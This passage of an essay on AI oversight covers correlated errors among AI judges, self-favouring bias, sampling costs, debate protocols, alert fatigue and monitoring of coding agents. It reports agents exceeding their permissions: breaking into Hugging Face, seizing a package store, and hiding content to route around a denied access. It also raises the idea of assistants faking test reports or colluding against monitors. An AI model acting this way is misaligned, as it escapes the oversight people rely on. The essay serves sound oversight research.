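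The programs then ran on a million random test cases. Twenty-three of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, often because part of the problem was hard. For example, to check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

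Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. They had concluded only that voting was less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems, running models from several companies, produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common fault was to use the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though different agents had written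 them in different languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, most of this gain came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. The worst groups failed 419 times, because at least two of their three members shared a fault. A vote among three analysis assistants would probably work similarly, removing one assistant's blunders but keeping any mistake that two of them make.

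### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and that 349 models gave to another 12,032. Good models often agree simply because both are right, so the paper examines only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among the 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. Among the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

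Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so comparing pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same maker or with the same architecture shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different makers. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Using assistants from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will differ.

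Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. They measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models each get 90% of questions right, then by chance both will be right or both wrong on 82% of them. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity score is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for the models' confidence. They compared 130 models, pairing only those from different developers, and found that the score still rose with accuracy.

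Kim and colleagues then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%. This is a correlation, but the researchers describe a simple way it can arise, which is that a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself. An honest assistant could likewise approve a bad step in an agent's reasoning because it would have taken the same step.

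How much two models' errors overlap depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, while most of the other models tested had correlations of about 0.90 with one another. None of these tasks involved reading agents' transcripts, so an overseer can't safely assume that any of these figures apply to that work.

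### What ten assistants are worth

A company could measure the overlap itself. Suppose it plants 40 false test reports in its transcripts, and two assistants each miss eight. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss only one or two of the same reports. If they both miss the same six, the correlation between their errors is 0.69, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For n assistants whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent checks is

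n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The two assistants count as about 1.2. Ten assistants with r = 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6. A hundred would count as only slightly more, because the result can't exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here.

The formula comes from the statistics of averages. Averaging n independent ratings divides the variance of their error by n, and averaging correlated ratings divides it by the smaller number above. The formula assumes that the assistants' errors are about equally large and that their ratings get equal weight. Suppose nine of ten assistants are identical copies and the tenth is unrelated to them. The formula gives 1.2, but an overseer who used only one copy and the tenth assistant would have two independent opinions. The formula also doesn't measure how good the checks are, since two independent assistants can both be poor.

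In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven makers judged how pairs of sentences were related. One hundred people had labelled each question, and the majority's label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. A second method, which doesn't assume the same correlation for every pair of models, gave almost the same number. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

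People disagree about many of these questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent models. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4 to 6, so the overlap isn't just a result of hard questions.

Other panels give similar figures:

| Panel | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model making forecasts | 1.4 |
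| 21 judge set-ups labelling products | 2.6 |
| 32 judges on three sets of language questions | 2.0 to 2.2 |

The forecasters come from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the product labels from *SynthAVE* (2026), and the 32 judges from *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026). The same 32 judges counted as 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by how well they reproduced the full spread of human opinion. A panel with a low number can still be useful. The one in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members, whereas Kohli's did no better than its best member.

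### Models that favour their own work

A model that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that simple comparisons don't separate these two explanations. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) separated them by holding the answer fixed. Eight recent models from four makers answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question with their authorship hidden. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven.

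Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99% of their rivals, but the other models also ranked them highest, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Telling the models who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, which suggests that they respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Hiding an agent's identity from an assistant would therefore do little to reduce the bias. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear whose rankings were more accurate.

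This is a reason for caution about the Hugging Face investigation, in which Sol read transcripts of agents, including copies of itself. However, ranking medical answers is very different from reading agent transcripts.

An assistant may also be lenient because of where the text it is judging appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions either in the conversation where the models appeared to have taken them or in a new one. The models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own. In a test on software repairs, a correct repair got a higher rating than an incorrect one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when the model wrote and rated the repair in the same response. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written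 after reading planted instructions.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its leniency. The remedy is to give the transcript to an assistant in a new conversation instead of asking the agent how its work went. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks, so the effect over a long run is uncertain. They note that the leniency resembles AIs covering for one another but can arise without intent to deceive. Finding that an assistant goes easy on a copy of itself therefore doesn't show that the two are conspiring.

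### Mixing makers and generations

Using assistants from several makers may reduce shared blind spots less than people expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same maker and 0.39 between models from different makers. Keeping only the best model from each maker reduced the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same questions. *SynthAVE* found a larger benefit, with correlations of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Mixing makers also helps if the worry is dishonesty, since copies of one model might protect each other in ways that a test of honest errors wouldn't reveal.

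Another option is to use older models as monitors. When OpenAI described how it monitors its own coding agents, a reader asked online whether a scheming model would report itself. A researcher at the company agreed that this was a concern and said that several monitors, including older models, read every run, but that it made sense to rely mainly on the most powerful ones. Another reader warned that small versions of new models are a poor substitute for older models, because developers distil the small versions from the large ones and may pass on the same faults.

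An older model may understand less than a current one, but it can still be the better second reader if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a company's main assistant misses 10 of 100 false test reports. A second up-to-date assistant also misses 10, including eight of the same ones, so together they miss eight. An older model misses 30, but only five of those are among the main assistant's 10, so it and the main assistant together miss five.

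This works only if the overseer investigates everything either assistant flags. If the overseer counts only what both flag, the main assistant and the older model find just 65 of the 100. The older model will probably also raise more false alarms. It adds nothing if it can't understand what it reads, which would be a serious risk with the compressed messages the agents wrote during the Hugging Face attack.

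Li and colleagues found that weaker models can improve even a majority vote. They took the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced one or two with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were more diverse and got 1 to 11 more questions right per 1,000. These gains are small, and the researchers picked the panels using the same questions they scored them on. Still, the result suggests that a company should choose a second assistant that catches what the first one misses. A test with planted reports would show what each one catches.

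The same transcript can mislead all the assistants that read it, even if different developers made them. If the only evidence about the tests in a transcript is an agent's false claim that they all passed, ten unrelated models may all accept it. Even a copy of one of those models could correct them if it read the operating system's log instead.

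## What it costs to check an assistant's account

Since a second assistant can repeat the first one's mistakes, people have to check some of the work themselves, and they have little time for it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attention now limits what the company's agents can produce. By August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) highlights the report's estimates of how long people would need to read everything their agents write in a week: 12 hours for someone in marketing, 43 for someone in finance, and 424 for an engineer or researcher, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

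Employees have responded with what the report calls "meta-work", such as monitoring agents, building tools that show what agents are doing, and having one agent review another's output. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions and is highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. These figures include managing agents as well as checking them, so the share spent on checking must be smaller. Agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. That may tempt a company to check less, though Hochstein notes that the report doesn't examine whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

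### Four kinds of claim

Nobody needs to read everything to check one statement. How much they need to read depends mostly on what kind of statement it is.

| Claim | How to check it | Does a person's work grow with the number of agents? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent did X | Open one citation | No |
| Most agents did X | Read a random sample | Hardly, once the system is large |
| No agent did X | Search every record | Yes, unless an AI does the searching |
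| X happened because of Y | Change Y and run the agents again | Only if many agents have to run together |

An overseer can check an assistant's claim that an agent used an administrator's password by reading the relevant passage. This takes a few minutes whether the system has 10 agents or 10,000. It takes longer if the passage can't be understood without reading what came before, as with the Hugging Face attackers' messages.

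To check that most agents ran all their tests, the overseer can read a random sample. If a share p of n sampled agents did so, the true share is probably within this distance of p:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 70 of 100 agents in the sample ran their tests, the margin of error is 9 percentage points. The true share is then probably between 61% and 79%, so the overseer can safely say that "most" agents ran their tests. The formula doesn't include the total number of agents, so 100 transcripts would also be enough for a system a thousand times larger. The overseer would have to read many more if the true share were close to half. If it were 52%, being confident that it is more than half would take about 2,400 transcripts from a very large system, or about 840 from a system with 1,300.

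Sampling is much less useful for showing that something never happened. If n random transcripts contain no instance of an event, we can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in less than about 3/n of all transcripts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event occurs in a share p of transcripts, the chance that n random transcripts all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. An overseer who reads 300 random transcripts and finds no agent opening customers' payment details can conclude, with the same confidence, that this happened in fewer than about 1% of transcripts.

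In a system of 1,300 agents, 1% is still 13 agents. If 13 transcripts contain the event and the overseer reads 100 at random, the chance of missing all of them is about

(1 − 100/1,300)¹³ ≈ 35%

The overseer would have to read about 270 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 13. If only one agent had opened the payment details, the overseer would have to read 1,235 for the same chance. If the system grew tenfold and 1% of agents still misbehaved, about 300 transcripts would be enough, but if only one agent misbehaved, the overseer would have to read 12,350.

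An AI can search every transcript instead, and then the overseer mainly needs to know its recall. The rule of three applies here too. If someone plants 60 examples in the transcripts and the AI finds them all, its recall for events like those is probably above 95%. Sixty examples are enough for a system of any size, so the amount of checking doesn't grow with the system. However, the planted examples have to resemble real events, which is difficult if nobody has ever seen one. A dishonest assistant could also learn to recognise planted examples, report all of them and omit a real one.

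Checking a cause usually means running agents again. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether agents make false test reports because they can report only "pass" or "fail". Half of the new runs keep the old form and half allow a third status, "not run". For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, each half needs about

16 × p(1 − p)/d²

runs, where d is the difference between the two rates of false reports and p is their average. If the new status would cut false reports from 70% to 10%, about 11 runs of each version are enough. If it would cut them only to 65%, the overseer needs about 1,400 of each. A cause that accounts for most of a problem is therefore cheap to confirm, and a minor one is expensive.

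The number of agents matters if the suspected cause is how they affect one another. To test whether the shared file of tips spread the bakery agent's bad habit, the company would have to run many teams together, and all of those teams would count as one run.

### Pairs and groups

Claims about how agents work together can get expensive very quickly. Each of n agents could pair up with n − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

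n(n − 1)/2

A system of 10,000 agents has 49,995,000 possible pairs and about 167 billion possible groups of three. Doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the number of transcripts but quadruples the number of pairs, so an overseer checking every pair for collusion would fall behind as the system grew.

Most pairs of agents may never have had any contact, and an overseer who knows which ones did can ignore the rest. If the 10,000 agents work in 100 separate groups of 100, only 495,000 pairs are in the same group, about 1% of the total. But confirming that no agent contacted another group requires searching everything. The overseer can't assume the agents stayed separate because they were meant to, since OpenAI meant the Hugging Face attackers to work alone and they didn't.

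### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used agents to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and took about 88 hours. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,250 working years to read.

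OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is correct. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check without taking the company's word for the mathematics. The work needed to check the proof depends on its length, not on how many agents wrote it.

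Lean confirms that the agents' conclusion follows from defined assumptions, but a person still has to compare that conclusion with the original question. In OpenAI's proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI says the proof settles versions of the Navier-Stokes problem included in the official statement. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the proof as apparently eligible for the $1 million prize, but only through a controversial loophole.

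The same check was needed on a larger scale in October, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of them, about 156, came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This work grows with the number of results, but a mathematician can compare the two statements of a problem without reading the proof.

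It is much harder to establish how the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been making progress on related problems, and OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours of their work. The two had been putting their unpublished drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI about this and was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer when he asked again about training. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

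OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that, "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day the company told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. This claim is much stronger, but as worded it doesn't cover older prompts or Alpöge's.

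An outsider checking all this would face several kinds of claim that are hard to check. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so confirming that none of them found the pair's work means searching the whole record. An assistant could do that in about five and a half hours at the highest rate the Hugging Face investigators had. Confirming that no drafts reached the training data means searching data that only OpenAI holds. If some drafts did reach it, showing that they made a difference might require training another model without them and repeating the run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the run cost millions of dollars.

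Comparing the two proofs takes less effort but is less conclusive. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's, while OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly and denies any influence. Even a close resemblance could have an innocent explanation, because Buckmaster credits much of his success to earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

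### How two AIs could save a judge's time

Agent records rarely contain anything as easy to check as a Lean proof. Some researchers hope to make checking similarly easy by having two AIs argue. Suppose one assistant counts 91 false test reports among 1,300 transcripts and another counts 80. The overseer asks both for counts of the first 650 transcripts and the last 650. Their totals differ, so they must disagree about at least one half. The overseer keeps halving the disputed set until, after at most 11 rounds, the assistants disagree about a single transcript, which the overseer reads. If either assistant has judged every transcript correctly, the overseer will find that it is right about this one. For 1.3 million transcripts, the overseer would need only 21 rounds.

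Having an opponent argue against the assistant also makes it easier to test a claim that no agent did something. The opponent searches the records and, if the claim is false, cites a passage that shows an agent doing it. The overseer then has only that passage to check.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this approach for AI in general in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two AIs take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the more truthful and useful information. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. Their proposal borrows from interactive proofs, a part of computer science that studies how a weak checker can test a powerful but untrustworthy machine by questioning it. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle problems whose answers have short proofs, a class called NP. With a debate between two perfect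 players, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

"AI safety via debate" reports a small test of debate using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, identified 59.4% of digits correctly from random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters arguing for different digits chose the pixels.

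The honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to play perfectly against a liar. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces this burden for questions that people could in principle answer through a long series of small judgements. The honest debater needs to do only somewhat more work than the series would take, and a person has to make only a few of the judgements, however long the series is. Where the judgements are partly random, the result holds only if small errors in them can't change the final answer much.

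A liar can still win by splitting a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, at least one of them wrong, so that nobody can find the fault. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem, known as an obfuscated argument. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover can then dispute these estimates, and the debate continues on a smaller claim. The estimator can cast doubt on the whole argument without finding the faulty step. If it says that each of 200 steps is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 13%, assuming errors are independent. The protocol also requires stability, which means a correct answer must have some supporting argument that still holds when the probabilities change slightly.

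The later paper *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) looks at how much of a debate the judge has to read. For problems that debate can decide efficiently, this amount grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, as does the amount an overseer reads when they keep halving the transcripts.

These theorems are about ideal debaters, but experiments with real ones are encouraging for questions that a text can answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read, and could show the judges verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters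 had a text that the judge didn't, but results were mixed for other tasks, such as mathematics, where the judge lacked ability rather than information.

### Whether agents' records fit the theory

An overseer and an analysis assistant are in much the same position as Khan and colleagues' judges and debaters, since the assistant has read a long text and the overseer hasn't. Debate should work well for counts, dates and who sent which message, because a person can settle each dispute by reading a passage in the text.

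Other disputes end at a passage that people interpret differently. If two assistants argue over whether an agent was entitled to use a password, they may narrow the question to one instruction to "use whatever access you need". The overseer still has to decide what the company meant. Stability is also doubtful in this case, because the conclusion depends on one ambiguous line. It is more plausible where dozens of separate records support the same conclusion.

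The theory assumes that both debaters can appeal to the truth. If no system recorded an event, neither debater can cite it, and if an agent falsified its transcript, the dishonest debater may have the better quotation. The overseer would need a separate record to settle the dispute, as when the Hugging Face investigators traced 100 random messages.

The opponent also has to notice the error. Researchers designed debate mainly to deal with dishonest AIs, and it is less effective against honest mistakes that both debaters share. Rewarding debaters for finding faults in each other's arguments may make them search harder, but it can't give them knowledge that neither has. They might also cooperate against the judge, though the rewards are meant to prevent this.

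Debaters can point out that a causal explanation fits the records badly, and they can propose an experiment. If both debaters' explanations fit the records, the overseer still needs new runs to decide between them.

### When explanations help people check

Overseers more often get a single explanation than a debate. Many experiments have found that people accept wrong answers from an AI about as often with an explanation as without one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this happens because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. The paper tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

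In difficult mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve alone, an explanation that was easy to follow made people rely less on wrong answers. It made little difference in easy mazes, where people could check the answer without it. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

A rough version of their reasoning is that checking is worthwhile when

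cost of checking < chance of an error × loss if the error goes unnoticed

Suppose an assistant's answers are wrong 5% of the time and an unnoticed error costs the shop £200. Checking an answer is then worth up to £10, or 15 minutes of an overseer's time at £40 an hour. An explanation that cuts the check from 30 minutes to five makes it worth doing. If the explanation only sounds convincing, the check still takes 30 minutes, and the overseer has even less reason to do it because an error seems less likely. This can happen even when the assistant is not trying to mislead anyone.

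*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't allow this. A marked route through a maze is easy to verify because anyone can follow it to the exit. But a list of the factors that influenced a prediction usually doesn't help people verify the prediction, which can be wrong even if the list is accurate.

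Studies of language models have mostly supported this view. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged factual claims with help from either a model's explanation or passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and those who read explanations were faster, but they tended to follow the explanation when it was wrong. Showing people arguments on both sides reduced this problem but did no better than giving them the passages.

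Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment, with 308 people, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. The experiment used short factual questions, which a person can often settle in a minute by reading a source. An overseer given a transcript of 2 million tokens as a source would save very little work unless the citation pointed to the right passage.

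## Whether assistants can raise the right alarms

If an assistant read every run and reported anything that looked wrong, the overseer would not have to think of the right question, but most of the alarms would probably be false.

### A hundred incidents in ten million runs

Suppose agents complete 10 million runs, and 100 of these contain a serious incident. A detector catches 95% of the incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs. It raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take one person about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year.

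Catching all 100 incidents would add only five true alarms and would not reduce the 10,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless runs.

Most alarms are false because incidents are so rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Stefan Axelsson with formalising this problem for computer security. If half the runs in a test contained incidents, 99.9% of the same detector's alarms would be true. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore warns that a detector's benchmark score is a poor guide to its performance in real use, where incidents are far rarer.

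Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks, already work under these conditions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites one centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01%, or 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% of the alerts correctly matched a suspicious pattern, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. An assistant that can look up the reason might clear many of these, which a fixed rule can't do. Most organisations receive far fewer alerts, and *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median at roughly 100 a day.

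### What people do with too many alarms

People who receive many unnecessary alarms may stop paying attention to the important ones, a problem called alert fatigue. Hospitals have studied it for decades because their software warns doctors about risky prescriptions. In 2006, van der Sijs and others found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. A later review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found nearly the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%.

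Many of the warnings are wrong, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors have stopped reading them. Across those studies, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. At one teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the overrides were probably sound.

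Better evidence of fatigue would be that people respond less well to alarms as the alarms accumulate. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of nurses in UK hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported being less vigilant and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports, and busy shifts could have caused both the alerts and the overrides.

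Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command, and users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

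The drop in the rejection rate from 17% to 5% fits with fatigue, but testers were already approving about five in six dangerous commands early on. They may have been less careful than usual because the test put none of their own files at risk. The company was also making a case for its own classifier. Still, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests people pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions than to a stream of small ones.

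Many users avoid requests to approve an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases, the request showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files.

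Letting people set the rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote their own rules for when an agent should ask for their approval. Agents using these rules took 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking people about more actions can make a system less safe, because each request uses some of their attention. But people may supervise differently as they gain experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

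### Seven alarms a day from OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that raised few enough alarms for people to investigate. It reads the conversations, actions and visible reasoning of the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of a session ending, then sends suspicious cases to staff with a category and a severity level. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations led to moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking misbehaviour. None reached the highest level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

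That is about seven moderate alerts a day, and at most one for every 10,000 runs. The monitor therefore raises moderate alerts no more than a tenth as often as the imaginary detector wrongly flags harmless runs. It also found real problems, including an agent that had been denied access and tried to get around the restriction by hiding suspicious content and building a command from small, harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI discovered that its own instructions had encouraged this. Changing them made such incidents less common but did not end them.

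A low number of alarms could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed much of their misbehavior. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is some evidence that it works. But the cases employees overlook may also be hard for a monitor to catch, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use. The absence of top-level alerts is therefore weak evidence that no agent was scheming.

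### Coverage, detection and response

The events of the following summer showed that a company can have a good monitor and still miss an attack by its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its monitors of visible reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack. This was a failure of coverage, and a more accurate monitor would not have helped. Other people and tools did notice warning signs, as OpenAI's technical report shows:

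| Date | Warning sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board or grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected an agent scanning the network | On-call staff traced this to the hacking evaluation and the message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop |
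| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package store | Responders found that agents had taken control of the store and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI learned of the break-in after Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and first found evidence linking it to its own agents on 20 July.

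Agents obtained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, but responders failed to detect this until 5 July, even though they had investigated the network scan in between. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue was a failure of response, because staff already knew that agents were communicating and using the store to reach other parts of the network. Staff may have thought this was normal for agents whose task was to attack software. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

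OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it had in August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But the company made this estimate after the attack, and for its retrospective review it had improved its monitors specifically to find this kind of behaviour. It doesn't say how many false alarms the August system would also have raised. The page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run, which the on-call staff did not do on 27 June.

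An alarm prevents harm only if the monitor reads the run, detects the incident, and staff respond properly. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its runs, its monitor detects 95% of the incidents in them, and staff respond properly to half of the true alarms. The company then stops 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 43%, of incidents. Improving detection to 99% raises this to only 45%, while getting staff to respond properly to 90% of true alarms instead raises it to 77%. Making the monitor more honest wouldn't help with runs it doesn't read or alarms that people dismiss.

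OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 and agents gained full control of an underlying machine at 15:59, so a pause after 30 minutes might have prevented that. But the rule makes false alarms more disruptive, because a doubtful alarm now stops work. A company could not apply the rule to 10,000 false alarms, so it has to reserve it for a small number of severe alarms, which a person or a system has to select.

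### What people lose when they filter the alarms

The most obvious way to select alarms is to rank them and read from the top. If staff can check 500 of the 10,095 alarms in the example, a random selection will contain about five of the 95 true ones. A good ranking could include most of them, but nobody would read the rest of the list. The ranking also has to distinguish among the most suspicious cases. If 0.05% of harmless runs receive the highest possible score, 5,000 false alarms share that score, and no cut-off score can reduce the list to 500.

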